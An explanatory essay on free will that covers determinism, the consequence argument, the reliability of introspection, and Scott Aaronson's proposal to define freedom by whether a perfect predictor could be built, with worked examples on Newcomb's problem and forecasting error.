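# Free will as a question of prediction, and what introspection can tell us about agency

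## What people disagree about when they disagree about free will

Free will is the control people take themselves to have over what they choose and do. Someone who regrets a decision assumes they could have decided otherwise, and someone who plans for next year assumes the outcome is at least partly up to them. Philosophers disagree about what this control is and whether anyone has it. Much of the interest comes from morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), most parties to the dispute agree that nobody can be morally responsible without free will.

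Two people who seem to disagree about free will may be answering different questions, even about an ordinary choice. Ted, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, sees on a Saturday afternoon that a football game is starting on television and goes to the fridge for a beer. Did the state of the world long before Ted's birth, together with the laws of nature, already fix that he would go? Could anybody with good enough instruments have forecast it? As he got up, did it seem to him that he could just as well have stayed on the sofa? A yes to any one of these questions leaves the other two open.

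### Determinism and Laplace's demon

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Its most famous statement is in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The book grew out of a lecture of 1795 and appeared in English in 1902. Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every thing at a single instant, and could analyse all that data. To this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Later writers call it Laplace's demon.

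Laplace took astronomy as his model. Halley had used the laws of motion to predict a comet's return, and it came back. Laplace thought that a single molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, and that only human ignorance makes the two look different. He thought the same of the will, and held that people who believe they chose between two indifferent things without any motive have lost sight of their reasons.

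The thesis concerns the whole state of the world. It worries people because it claims that the state of the world in 1900, plus the laws of nature, entails that Ted gets the beer. Just before he got it, Ted saw the game, felt a bit thirsty and remembered other pleasant Saturdays, but those look like his reasons for getting a beer, which hardly threaten his freedom. They are also not strictly sufficient for his choice, since a phone call with bad news or a change of mind would have kept him from the fridge.

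### Why a fixed future need not be a predictable one

Laplace's picture joins two ideas, that the future is fixed and that somebody could know it. Either can be true without the other, although the philosopher Karl Popper defined determinism in terms of predictability.

A ball rolls on a frictionless billiard table with a round post in the middle. The ball obeys Newton's laws, so its starting position and direction fix its whole path. Each time it hits the post, the curved surface spreads neighbouring paths further apart. If each collision multiplies an error in the ball's direction by ten, a forecaster who measured the direction to within a millionth of a degree will be off by as much as a degree after six collisions, and after eight the forecast is worthless. Predicting one more collision requires measuring the direction ten times more precisely. Physicists call a system like this chaotic,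 because its future is fixed but a forecaster with limited instruments soon loses track of it.

A radioactive atom is the opposite case. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nothing about the atom's present state determines when it will decay, but the theory gives the exact probability that it will survive for any given time. If its half-life is T, the probability that it survives for a time t is one half raised to the power t/T, which is a half after one half-life and a quarter after two. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Scott Aaronson (2013) counts such an atom as predictable, because he defines a system as predictable in principle if some physically possible technology could calculate the correct probabilities for its behaviour without destroying it.

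Some physicists prefer David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, in which hidden facts determine when an atom decays. Aaronson points out that this version makes exactly the same predictions as the standard one. So the decay is determined under Bohm's theory but not under the standard one, even though physicists can predict it equally well with either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, for human beings and other finite forecasters, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all". People still disagree sharply about which of them, if either, threatens freedom. The encyclopedia says people fear being marionettes, and a marionette is controlled by its strings whether or not anyone is watching them. Aaronson takes nearly the opposite view. Anyone can claim that all events are determined, either by a book that only God can read or by hidden variables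 added to the present state until it fixes the future. No discovery could refute this claim, and Aaronson thinks it is too weak to threaten any free will worth discussing. This is a good objection to determinism asserted as an article of faith, but it has less force against a definite set of deterministic laws that people have tested, as they had tested Newton's by Laplace's day. Given such laws, people can worry about being marionettes even if no one can predict what they will do.

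### The consequence argument

The best-known reason for thinking that determinism would rule out free will is the consequence argument of the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen. It runs in four steps:

1. If determinism is true, the state of the world in the remote past, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that anyone does today.
2. Nobody today can alter the remote past or the laws of nature.
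3. So, if determinism is true, nobody can alter what they do today.
4. So, if determinism is true, nobody has free will.

Between steps 2 and 3, the argument relies on a principle that *A master argument for incompatibilism?* spells out: whatever is a consequence of things beyond our control is itself beyond our control. Van Inwagen says in *Thinking about Free Will* that the idea came up in a conversation between graduate students in 1965. He supports it with the case of Alice, a prisoner in a deterministic world who is going to stay in her cell. If she escaped instead, then either the present would have been disconnected from the past, or the past would have been different all the way back to the Big Bang, or the laws of nature would have been different. Van Inwagen thinks it obvious that Alice can bring about none of these, so she cannot escape. Journals at first rejected the argument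 because the referees thought its conclusion was plainly false.

The three standard positions on free will are three responses to this argument. Hard determinists accept all four steps, believe that determinism is true, and conclude that nobody has free will. Libertarians (in the non-political sense) also accept the four steps but are sure that people have free will, so they infer that determinism is false. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist in a world governed wholly by impersonal laws, so they must find a fault in the reasoning, usually in the move to step 3 or step 4. Less commonly, philosophers think free will is impossible for creatures like us whether or not determinism is true, and Aaronson explores a reply that denies step 2 for certain microscopic facts about the past.

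The problem remains if we replace determinism with chance. Aaronson observes that the argument is essentially the same if the remote past fixes only the probabilities of today's choices. Most compatibilists accept quantum mechanics and think it has almost no bearing on their view.

The most admired compatibilist objection to step 3 is David Lewis's. *Thinking about Free Will*, a review of van Inwagen's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, defends it. Lewis agreed that nobody can break a law of nature, if that means doing something that is, or that causes, a breach of the law. But suppose that Ted, in a deterministic world, could have stayed on the sofa. It follows only that, had he stayed, some small departure from the actual laws would have happened shortly beforehand, and his staying would not have caused it. The review gives the example of a woman who has a button in front of her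 and no wish to press it. She says that she could have pressed it, and that if she had, she would have wanted to a moment earlier. So she was able to do something such that, had she done it, the recent past would have been slightly different, yet nobody would conclude that she has power over the past.

Van Inwagen responds by denying that she could have pressed the button. On his view, a person who sees every reason to do one thing and none to do another is unable to do the other. He accepts that people therefore act freely only on the few occasions when they deliberate and find no obvious answer, and that someone who picks up a ringing telephone without thinking was not able to let it ring. Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist philosopher, thanked van Inwagen for the "lovely reductio" of the incompatibilist position. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece calls Lewis's reply decisive, while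 granting that it leaves compatibilism itself unproved. It is safer to conclude only that Lewis showed the argument depends on a disputable notion of ability, and that van Inwagen's defence of that notion makes freedom much rarer than most people suppose.

Van Inwagen reports a late 2009 online survey of philosophers in which 59.1% accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, 13.7% libertarianism and 12.3% the view that there is no free will. He warns against reading much into the figures, because by then many philosophers were using "compatibilism" for the claim that determinism leaves room for moral responsibility, while he uses "free will" to mean the ability to act otherwise than one does. Someone could be a compatibilist in the newer sense and still accept the consequence argument.

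### What a person can report from the inside

The four steps include neither a forecaster nor feelings, but most people's belief in free will starts with the feeling of being able to choose. People who rely on that feeling are relying on introspection, which means learning about one's own mind by attending to it directly rather than by watching one's behaviour. A man who learns that he is angry by seeing his face in a mirror has not introspected. According to the minimal conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), introspection produces judgments only about one's own mind, not about other minds or the outside world, and only about what is happening now or has just happened.

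Ted might report four different things about his trip to the fridge. He might report a present experience, such as thirst or the sense that getting up is his own doing. He might report his decision to fetch a beer. He might say that thirst caused the decision. Or he might say that the decision was undetermined, so that with exactly the same past and the same laws of nature he could have stayed where he was.

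Some of these reports deserve more trust than others. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson wrote the most famous attack on self-knowledge, and even they held that people know their current sensations and attitudes with "near certainty". Psychologists in general trust what people say about their attitudes more than what they say about the causes of those attitudes, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they have no accepted measure of an attitude that would overrule the person's own word. According to Von Eckhardt's *Introspection, psychology of* (2017), Nisbett and Wilson think that people draw on an implicit common-sense theory when they explain their own responses. Ted's "because I was thirsty" would then be much what a neighbour on the same sofa would have guessed. Other psychologists, including Ericsson and Simon, have tried to work out when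 such reports are reliable, so psychologists don't dismiss them all.

The claim that a decision was undetermined is broader still, because it concerns how the decision relates to the entire earlier state of the world and to the laws of physics, and most of that lies outside Ted's mind. He may well notice no cause that compelled him, but this is different from noticing that there was none, and Laplace's remark about forgotten reasons is aimed at people who confuse the two. Some philosophers argue that the experience of choosing does present the choice as undetermined, and that people should trust it unless they have reason not to. But they can't justify that trust by pointing to introspection of thirst or pain, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions, people may not introspect everything by the same mechanism. Likewise, a person who is very bad at explaining their choices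 may still describe accurately how choosing feels.

### Defining free will and finding evidence for it

An operational definition specifies a procedure and the result for which a word applies. A clinic might define fever as a thermometer reading above 38 °C. Two nurses who disagree about whether a patient has a fever can then take the patient's temperature, though the definition may miss part of what people meant by "fever" before thermometers existed.

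A replacement question is similar to an operational definition, but looser. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with whether a computer could pass for a human being in a typed conversation. He called the two questions closely related but did not say they were the same. For Aaronson, a good replacement captures enough of the original question that its answer would be hard to ignore, and is precise enough to show which experiments or theorems would count as progress. Aaronson proposes asking whether a physically possible machine could predict a person's choices, as a replacement for the question of free will rather than an account of what "free will" means.

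The feeling of freedom can also play two roles. If someone defines free will as having this feeling, then Ted is free whenever he feels free, whether or not determinism is true. A man who carries out a hypnotist's suggestion and feels that the idea was his own would also be acting freely. This definition leaves out most of what people have argued about when they argue about free will.

Someone who instead offers the feeling as evidence is making a riskier claim, because the feeling is then separate from free will and might mislead. By the rules of probability, the odds that Ted is free, once we learn that he feels free, equal the earlier odds multiplied by the probability that he would feel free if he were free, divided by the probability that he would feel free if he were not. If unfree creatures would feel exactly as he does, the two probabilities are equal and the odds don't change. Anyone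 who argues from the feeling therefore needs some reason to think that an unfree Ted would be less likely to have it.

A forecaster who gets Ted right every Saturday has good evidence that Ted is predictable, at least when it comes to beer. Concluding that Ted isn't free requires a further premise, that predictable people are not free, and many people reject it. Aaronson acknowledges that they would still call their actions free even if a computer in another room had predicted every one days in advance, as long as they had made the choices themselves.

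## Defining freedom by whether a perfect predictor could be built

Aaronson finds it hard to accept that a fully predictable person could be free. If a machine could forecast everything a person did, in practice as well as in principle, he thinks we might as well admit that we understand how that person works and stop crediting them with free will. But his proposal needs only the weaker claim that much of what people want to know when they ask about free will depends on how predictable they are.

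### Studying the "free" in free will and leaving out the "will"

Aaronson thinks "free will" combines the idea that nothing outside a person constrains their choice with the idea that the choice is really theirs. He sets aside the second idea because science can't test it. Whatever anyone discovers about a person's brain, a sceptic can insist that the true decider was God, the universe, or a demon impersonating that person, and no observation could show whether the sceptic is right. Constraint is easier to investigate, because scientists can ask whether facts they could learn about a person and their surroundings determine what the person will do, or at least the odds. Aaronson calls the person mechanistic if such facts exist, and says the person has Knightian freedom if they don't.

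Aaronson openly calls this a bait-and-switch, and says that Turing did the same with his imitation game. He argues that most progress on old philosophical problems has come from breaking off a piece that mathematics or experiment can handle, while philosophers go on debating how the piece relates to the whole. For instance, calculus gave mathematicians exact rules for adding up infinitely many numbers, but people still argue about infinity.

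The parallel with Turing is imperfect. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block points out that Turing was willing to treat success in his game as sufficient for thinking, so a machine might fail and still think. Aaronson tends to see unpredictability as necessary for free will, so a person might be unpredictable and still lack it. He writes that if someone found a fundamental reason why no machine could win the prediction game, it would be hard to see what more science could say in favour of free will. That claim is too strong, because meeting a necessary condition doesn't show that people have free will. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* calls the game fun but doubts that it tests free will. In a 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson replies to doubts of this kind that if the two questions do differ, the one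 people can investigate empirically is "a better question".

Aaronson also rules out appeals to inner experience, including his own and his readers'. If one person claims to know by introspection that free will exists, and another that it doesn't, nobody can refute either of them to their own satisfaction. A forecaster may still interview Ted and use whatever he says about his thirst or his plans, because anyone in the room can record his words, but may not treat Ted's sense of freedom as proof that he is free. Aaronson's reason explains why introspection can't settle a public dispute. It doesn't show that introspective reports have no value as evidence, since juries learn from witnesses who contradict each other.

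### Why known odds do not count as freedom

The word "Knightian" comes from the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in the 1920s about uncertainty that nobody can put reliable odds on. In Aaronson's example, almost anyone would give a 50% chance that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from today. But people have no agreed way to calculate the chance that humans will make contact with an alien civilisation within 500 years. A careful person might give only a range or decline to name a figure.

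Aaronson needs this distinction to answer an old argument that free will makes no sense because every event is either determined by earlier events or random, and neither is freedom. He agrees that randomness with known odds isn't freedom. If a robot broke ties between options by consulting radioactive atoms, and an engineer replaced the atoms with a program that generates random-looking numbers, nobody would think the robot had lost its free will. But an event can be undetermined without having odds that anyone could know, and Aaronson looks for freedom in events of this kind.

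Some critics, whom Aaronson calls Bayesian fundamentalists, deny that any event is subject to Knightian uncertainty. They hold that a rational person has a probability for everything, and that an observer could work out anyone's probability of alien contact from the bets they accept. Aaronson replies that a sensible person may refuse both sides of a bet. He adds that two people who reason flawlessly from different starting beliefs can arrive at different odds, and that nobody has shown which starting beliefs are correct. This is a fair answer to the claim that every event has one right probability. However, Knightian uncertainty does not by itself make an event free, since nobody thinks that alien contact is free just because we cannot put good odds on it.

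### Whether a perfect predictor would be a second person

Aaronson thinks Ted should care if somebody builds a perfect predictor of him, because nobody could state an operational difference between the predictor and a second Ted. Each would respond to every situation exactly as Ted would, so Aaronson asks what would justify calling one the real Ted and the other a mere model. If he is right, anyone who builds a perfect predictor of a person has copied that person and created the problems that come with copying people.

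Some of the problems are practical. A traveller could avoid months in a spacecraft by having a machine scan her body and send the data to Mars, where another machine would build a new body. Should somebody then painlessly kill the woman still on Earth? A mountaineer could leave a backup of himself at home in case he fell. If he came back safely and destroyed the backup, would that be murder, suicide or neither?

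Copies also make it hard to learn from evidence. Aaronson adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an experimenter tosses a fair coin while a patient lies unconscious in a white, windowless room. If it lands tails, she wakes him. If it lands heads, she first fills a thousand identical rooms with copies of him, then wakes them all. The patient wakes in a white room and wonders how the coin landed. Many people say heads is 50% likely, since the coin was fair.

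Now suppose that on heads 999 of the thousand rooms are blue, and the patient again wakes in a white one. Someone who answered 50% before should now give odds of 1,000 to 1 against heads, because the patient was certain to see white on tails but had only one chance in a thousand of seeing it on heads. That seems absurd to many people. They can avoid it by counting copies from the start, which makes heads a thousand times more likely than tails before the patient looks at the walls. The odds are then even in the case with blue rooms, but 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads when all the rooms are white, although the coin was fair and the patient has learned only that he is awake. So nobody can consistently answer 50% in both cases.

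Aaronson takes these puzzles as a reason to find out whether people can be copied. He doesn't treat them as evidence that copying is impossible, since it could be possible and still raise puzzles.

A copy of a person would probably make a good predictor. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, treats simulation as the model of a predictive process, in which someone puts a replica of the person in a replica of the situation and sees what it does. But one copy may not be enough if Ted chooses partly at random, because a single run gives only one outcome and Aaronson's predictor has to supply probabilities. A forecaster would need many copies, or one that she could reset and run again. After a hundred runs, she would typically know a 70% tendency to within about five percentage points.

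It is much less clear that a good predictor would have to be a copy. Aaronson's main argument for requiring a copy comes from a well-known puzzle about money.

### Newcomb's problem

A player faces two boxes. The small box holds $1,000, and the large box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the large box or take both, and keeps whatever is inside. A Predictor has already forecast the player's choice. If it forecast that the player would take only the large box, it put $1,000,000 in that box. Otherwise, it left the box empty. The Predictor has played hundreds of times and has never been wrong.

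Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem ever since Robert Nozick made it famous. It seems obvious that the player should take both boxes, because whether or not the million is there, both boxes together contain $1,000 more than the large box alone. Yet everyone who took both went home with $1,000, and everyone who took only the large box went home with a million.

Aaronson would take only the large box. A player can base the choice on anything, such as whether the name of a childhood friend has an even number of letters. To be reliable, the Predictor would need that memory and everything else the player might draw on. Aaronson calls this task "you-complete", a term adapted from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if solving it would let you solve every other problem in the class. He concludes that a reliable Predictor must be running a simulation so detailed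 that it amounts to another copy of the player. In that case, players can't be sure that they aren't the simulation. If they are, choosing only the large box causes the Predictor to put the million in, without affecting the past.

The example of the childhood friend shows what a Predictor would need in order to be right however the player decided. Most players don't decide by counting the letters in a friend's name. If a philosopher has published three articles in favour of taking both boxes, anyone who has read them can make a good forecast. Even a player who does count the letters can be predicted by someone who knows nothing about the player except the rule and the name.

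Aaronson could rescue the claim by making the task harder. Suppose the experimenter can add any instruction, such as "take only the large box if you have ever envied your brother", and the player always complies honestly. A Predictor that succeeded under every such instruction could answer every yes-or-no question about the player, including very private ones. It would plausibly need a full model of the person, but this is because it must handle unlimited instructions, which forecasting a single choice does not require.

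Lewis shows that the puzzle arises even if the Predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Let *a* be the player's confidence that the Predictor is right if the player takes both boxes, and *b* the player's confidence that it is right if the player takes only the large one. If we treat the choice as evidence about the forecast, taking only the large box is worth *b* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 + (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000. The large box alone is worth more whenever the average of *a* and *b* is greater than 0.5005. Lewis therefore thinks the Predictor could use a very poor replica of the player, such as another person in the same position, though he would take both boxes however good the Predictor was. Aaronson's reason for leaving the small box, that the player might be the Predictor's simulation, doesn't apply if the Predictor uses a questionnaire.

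An exact copy may not create the puzzle. Suppose a player chooses at random, takes only the large box 70% of the time, and knows this. The Predictor runs an exact copy, whose random events are independent of the player's. The copy takes only the large box 70% of the time regardless of what the player does, so *b* is 0.7 and *a* is 0.3. Their average is 0.5, which is below Lewis's threshold. The large box is equally likely to be full whatever the player chooses, so the player should take both. Lewis notes this exception for people who tend to choose at random.

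In a comment on *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, an early blog post about Newcomb's problem, Aaronson argued that quantum randomness in the brain wouldn't dissolve the paradox, because the Predictor needs only the probabilities of the player's choices. His argument works for the question of which probabilities a player should want to have, since players who are more likely to take only the large box will find it full more often. But it gives a player who chooses randomly no reason to leave the $1,000 behind on any particular occasion. Newcomb's problem is therefore weak support for treating predictors as copies.

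### Getting the right answers by a different process

Block imagined a machine to show that two things can behave alike when only one of them is intelligent. The number of conversations that people can type in an hour is enormous but finite. He supposes that programmers write down every one in which one party replies sensibly, and as his Aunt Bertha would, and store them all in the machine. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. When the interrogator responds, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. The machine can reply to anything the interrogator types as Aunt Bertha might, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since any wit in its replies came from the programmers.

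Block argues that the method would also work for a robot with eyes and ears. An intelligent creature could have senses that register only finitely many signals, in which case a finite catalogue could cover everything that might happen to it in a given period. A robot with Aunt Bertha's catalogue would behave as she does, but it would be odd to call it a second Aunt Bertha.

Aaronson can answer that nobody could build Block's lookup table. Block himself considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour's conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Even with only one stored reply to each thing the interrogator might say, the table would need about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries. Block responds that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence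 is. That is enough for his argument, but Aaronson is asking about machines that physics allows. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson stressed that the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber's *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) goes further and argues that no machine could pass the Turing test by memorisation.

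But Block has another example that needs no giant table. A computer starts with the position and velocity of every particle in a person's body and calculates how those particles will move as light from a screen reaches the eyes. A longer conversation means solving the same equations for longer. A more realistic version would track neurons or psychological states. Block suspects that none of these computers would think. They would predict what a thinking person would type, which isn't obviously the same as thinking.

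To support this, he imagines replacing the computer with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and has a manual describing the original person's psychology. Somebody asks the robot to name its favourite philosopher. The operator looks up the sounds, deduces the response and makes the robot say "Heraclitus", without understanding the question or the answer. Block admits that his argument is incomplete, and that intuitions about little people inside heads are easy to manipulate. His case is stronger against the lookup table, which nobody could build, than against the simulations, the kind of predictor Aaronson has in mind. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes even his lookup table argument. It argues that we can tell the table isn't intelligent from its linguistic behaviour, without considering its inner process.

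Even if a predictor did think exactly as Ted does, it might not be Ted. If the traveller breaks her leg on Earth after the machine has sent her data to Mars, the woman on Mars feels nothing, even though they have the same memories and make decisions in the same way. Aaronson himself assumes that the copies are separate people in his puzzle about the coloured rooms, since each copy wakes in only one room.

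These objections weaken the predictability criterion less than they may seem to, because Aaronson's formal definition of freedom doesn't mention copies. He uses the idea that a predictor is a copy to explain why prediction should bother us. Someone who thinks a perfect predictor would be a very good model that isn't conscious won't worry about whether switching it off is murder, but may still feel that a person isn't free if a machine can forecast everything that person does.

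### What a fair test of prediction would involve

Aaronson observes that killing a man is the surest way to make his behaviour predictable, so any definition of predictability has to exclude it. The definition can't exclude everything that affects the man, because even interviewing him or walking past him in the street does that. Aaronson sees no principle that separates fair methods from unfair ones, so he assumes that we begin with a list of allowed interventions. The list includes interviews, brain scans and perhaps tiny robots that explore the brain, but not killing. We may also leave out an operation that replaces each neuron with a microchip, since its success would show that the man is predictable after the operation, when the question was whether he was predictable before it.

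People also react to events that no forecaster could foresee, such as a phone call with bad news. Aaronson therefore lets the predictor receive a copy of whatever reaches the person's brain, including the signals in the optic and auditory nerves and the levels of hormones in the blood. He calls these the screenable inputs, and thought in 2013 that the technology to monitor them might plausibly exist in 50 or 100 years. The predictor then only has to forecast what the person would do if the call came.

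Whether a system counts as free can depend on which inputs the predictor receives. A thermostat would count as free if the predictor had no access to the room's temperature. To avoid calling something free for such a trivial reason, Aaronson wants to give the predictor as many inputs as possible. He would still probably leave out the exact quantum state of every photon that strikes the brain, because he sees no way to monitor that without drastic surgery.

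We must also say which behaviours the predictor has to forecast. Aaronson thinks this choice makes little difference. If a machine could predict a woman's hand movements in every situation, it could also predict her speech, because somebody could ask her to translate everything she says into sign language.

Finally, the definition must specify what the predictor's designer may know in advance. Predicting Ted would be trivial for a machine that already contained a magical copy of him, but impressive if the designer knew only that the subject would be a human being. So Aaronson specifies a reference class, such as *Homo sapiens*, and requires the machine to work on any member after studying that member for a while.

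As a result, the definition applies to classes rather than individuals, which is awkward. If a machine could predict everyone on Earth except one hermit, the whole human race would count as free, including the people the machine could predict. Shrinking the class to Ted alone doesn't help, because the designer could then build everything about Ted into the machine. Aaronson mentions a variant in which the machine needs to succeed only for most members of the class. The hermit then no longer makes everyone else free, but belongs to a mechanistic class despite being unpredictable.

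### The formal definition

A machine studies some member of the class from time 0 until time *t*, using any of the allowed interventions. At time *t* it must produce a rule that takes the person's future inputs and gives a probability for every possible course of behaviour from then on. *E* stands for these forecast probabilities, and *D* stands for the true ones, defined as those a godlike intelligence would give if it knew the exact physical state of the person and their surroundings at time *t*.

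Aaronson measures the gap between *E* and *D* by their variation distance. For each possible outcome *x*, take the difference between the two probabilities, ignoring its sign. Then add up all the differences and halve the total:

‖*E* − *D*‖ = ½ Σ |*E*(*x*) − *D*(*x*)|

The distance is 0 if the forecast is exactly right, and 1 if *E* assigns probability zero to every outcome that is possible under *D*. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that *E* and *D* assign to the same event.

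The machine is a (*t*, ε, δ)-predictor for the class if, for every member, the distance is less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The δ allows for unlucky inputs that neither the person nor the machine controls. A class is mechanistic if, for every ε and δ greater than zero, there is a time *t* and a machine that is a (*t*, ε, δ)-predictor for it, and free otherwise.

Under this definition, free people may have definite probabilities for each thing they might do. The godlike intelligence knows *D* whether or not they are free. They are free because no physically possible machine could get arbitrarily close to *D* by allowed means.

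In practice nobody has access to *D*, so it would be hard to tell whether a machine had succeeded. A designer could have the machine answer "50/50" to every yes-or-no question and claim that people really are that random. Aaronson would make the designer support that claim by showing that the forecast used everything measurable about the person. He thinks this would ultimately require a causal account that traced the remaining uncertainty to quantum events.

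### A person who chooses tea 70% of the time

Nora drinks either tea or coffee. Each time, she chooses tea with probability 0.70, independently of her earlier choices, and a forecaster puts the probability at 0.65. For a single drink, the forecast is off by 0.05 for both tea and coffee, and half the sum of these errors is 0.05. Most people would call that a good forecast.

Over 100 drinks, *D* and *E* are probabilities for whole sequences of choices, and the small error on each drink adds up. They differ most on the event that Nora has tea at least 68 times. The true probability of this is about 0.71, but a forecaster who puts the chance of tea at 0.65 for each drink gives it only about 0.30.

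| Number of drinks | Event with the largest disagreement | True probability | Forecast probability | Variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nora has tea | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 100 | Tea at least 68 times | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | Tea at least 676 times | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.91 |

Over 10,000 drinks the distance is greater than 0.999999, and it tends to 1 for any fixed error, however small. This follows from the law of large numbers. For example, 0.675 lies between the true probability and the forecast. As the number of drinks grows, the true probability that Nora has tea more than 67.5% of the time approaches 1, while the forecast probability approaches 0. A forecast of 0.699 would fail in the same way, but it would take more drinks.

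This is a problem for the definition, which requires the machine to forecast behaviour over an endless future. A bent coin can have any bias, and no finite number of tosses reveals that bias exactly, so any machine's forecast will be slightly wrong for almost all bent coins. Over an endless run of tosses, the distance between the forecast and the true distribution is then 1. Taken literally, the definition implies that bent coins are free. Yet they are clearly mechanistic in Aaronson's sense, because an experimenter can make the error in the estimated bias as small as she likes by tossing the coin more.

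Aaronson lists a variant that avoids this, in which the machine has to forecast behaviour only up to some finite time. For any fixed number of future tosses and any ε, enough practice makes a good forecast likely, but no single amount of practice is enough for every number of tosses. He jokes that whether humans are free might turn out to depend on the order of the quantifiers in the definition. The order does matter for bent coins, so anyone who uses the definition should decide how far ahead the machine must forecast before asking how long it needs to study its subject.

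The horizon matters for people too. If a forecaster learns about Nora only by counting her drinks, and watches *m* of them to forecast the next *n*, the variation distance will typically be about 0.4 × √(*n*/*m*) when *n* is much smaller than *m*. To get it down to 0.05, the forecaster must watch about 64 drinks for every one she forecasts. If Nora has three drinks a day, forecasting the next 1,000, which cover about eleven months, takes 58 years of watching. Nobody could forecast the rest of a person's life to this standard just by keeping a tally. The machine would have to calculate the probabilities from the activity in Nora's brain.

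Even a very good forecaster can fail the test over a long enough horizon. If an estimate for Nora were off by only 0.001, the distance over a million drinks would be about 0.72, but that would be a poor reason to call her free. Failing the test over a long horizon therefore means little unless the forecaster is also noticeably wrong about individual choices or short runs of them.

Suppose someone makes an exact copy of Nora, who also chooses tea with probability 0.70, independently of the original. They both have tea 49% of the time and both have coffee 9% of the time, so they disagree the other 42% of the time. A friend who guesses "tea" every time will be right 70% of the time, while the copy will match Nora only 58% of the time. But the copy has exactly the right probabilities, so its variation distance from Nora is 0 over any number of drinks. The friend's forecast amounts to a probability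 of 1 for tea, which is at a distance of 0.30 from Nora for one drink and almost 1 for a hundred. A copy of a random chooser can therefore pass Aaronson's test while disagreeing with the original nearly half the time.

Aaronson acknowledges that his definition does not limit how long the machine may study its subject. A class would count as mechanistic even if the machine needed 10¹⁰⁰ years with each person. He thinks a machine that needed 20 years of data to forecast the next five seconds would not threaten anyone's freedom, but that a machine able to forecast the next 20 years would be almost as hard to reconcile with free will as one able to forecast forever.

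## The case for trusting the feeling of freedom

As Ted gets up to fetch his beer, he feels that he could just as well stay on the sofa. Aaronson sets such feelings aside because people who disagree about them can't refute each other. But many philosophers think the feeling is the best evidence we have of free will. The philosopher Gregg Caruso quotes Ledger Wood's 1941 summary of their reasoning: "I feel myself free, therefore, I am free."

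### The argument from introspection

Wood's summary makes the argument sound rash. Its defenders usually have something more careful in mind:

1. When I choose, it seems to me that more than one option is open and that it is up to me which one I take.
2. If something seems to me to be so, I have reason to believe it unless I also have reason to doubt it.
3. I have no good reason to doubt that my options are open.
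4. So I have reason to believe that I am free.

The argument does not assume that introspection is always right. In *The Experience of Free Agency*, Deery and Nahmias (2023) trace the argument to the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, writing in 1788, and name Timothy O'Connor and Richard Swinburne among its recent defenders. In 1951, C. A. Campbell invited readers to try the "introspective experiment" themselves. He found that he could not help believing that the choice between two open possibilities lay with him "here and now, quite absolutely".

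These philosophers are libertarians, and they usually want to establish more than step 4. They think that people experience their choices as undetermined, and that this supports libertarianism. In *Libertarianism and Agentive Experience*, Capes argues that such experience can't support libertarianism. Suppose Ted correctly experiences his choice as undetermined. Many compatibilists can accept that. To support libertarianism, Ted would also have to experience indeterminism as something that freedom requires, and it is hard to see how anyone could experience that. Capes concludes that only philosophical argument can establish the requirement, and he seems to be right.

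Capes thinks the feeling of freedom is some evidence that he has free will, though perhaps not enough for him to know that he has it. It often seems to him that he could have done something else, within the limits of his character and circumstances, though it doesn't seem so when he pulls his toddler out of the way of a bus.

### How far the comparison with sight goes

People rely on the principle in step 2 whenever they use their eyes. Someone who sees a chair may believe there is a chair without first proving they aren't dreaming. O'Connor argued in 1995 that the experience of choosing deserves the same treatment. *Phenomenal Abilities* (Deery, Bedke and Nichols 2013) quotes his warning that similar doubts about other experiences would leave us with "a greatly diminished assessment of our knowledge of the world".

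This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the feeling of freedom just because it might be wrong. But Ted can also check that the chair is there by touching it, sitting on it, photographing it or asking a friend whether she sees it too. He has no second way of checking whether he could have stayed on the sofa, since he can't go back and choose again with everything else the same.

O'Connor has since become more cautious. In *How Do We Know That We Are Free?* (2019), he points out that the comparison with sight relies on several empirical assumptions. People in every culture would need to have the experience of freedom. The experience would have to produce the belief in freedom, but people might instead feel free because they already believe in moral responsibility. Choosing would have to produce the experience reliably, much as a chair in good light produces the experience of seeing a chair.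 And because nobody can feel anyone else's freedom, Ted would have to infer from his own case that his neighbour is free.

O'Connor doesn't think anyone has refuted these assumptions. In some people with brain disorders, a hand reaches for a stranger's glass of water while they feel no control over it. This shows that purposeful movement can occur without the experience of control, but not that people often make deliberate choices without it. Still, O'Connor finds the assumptions much less evident than the corresponding ones about sight.

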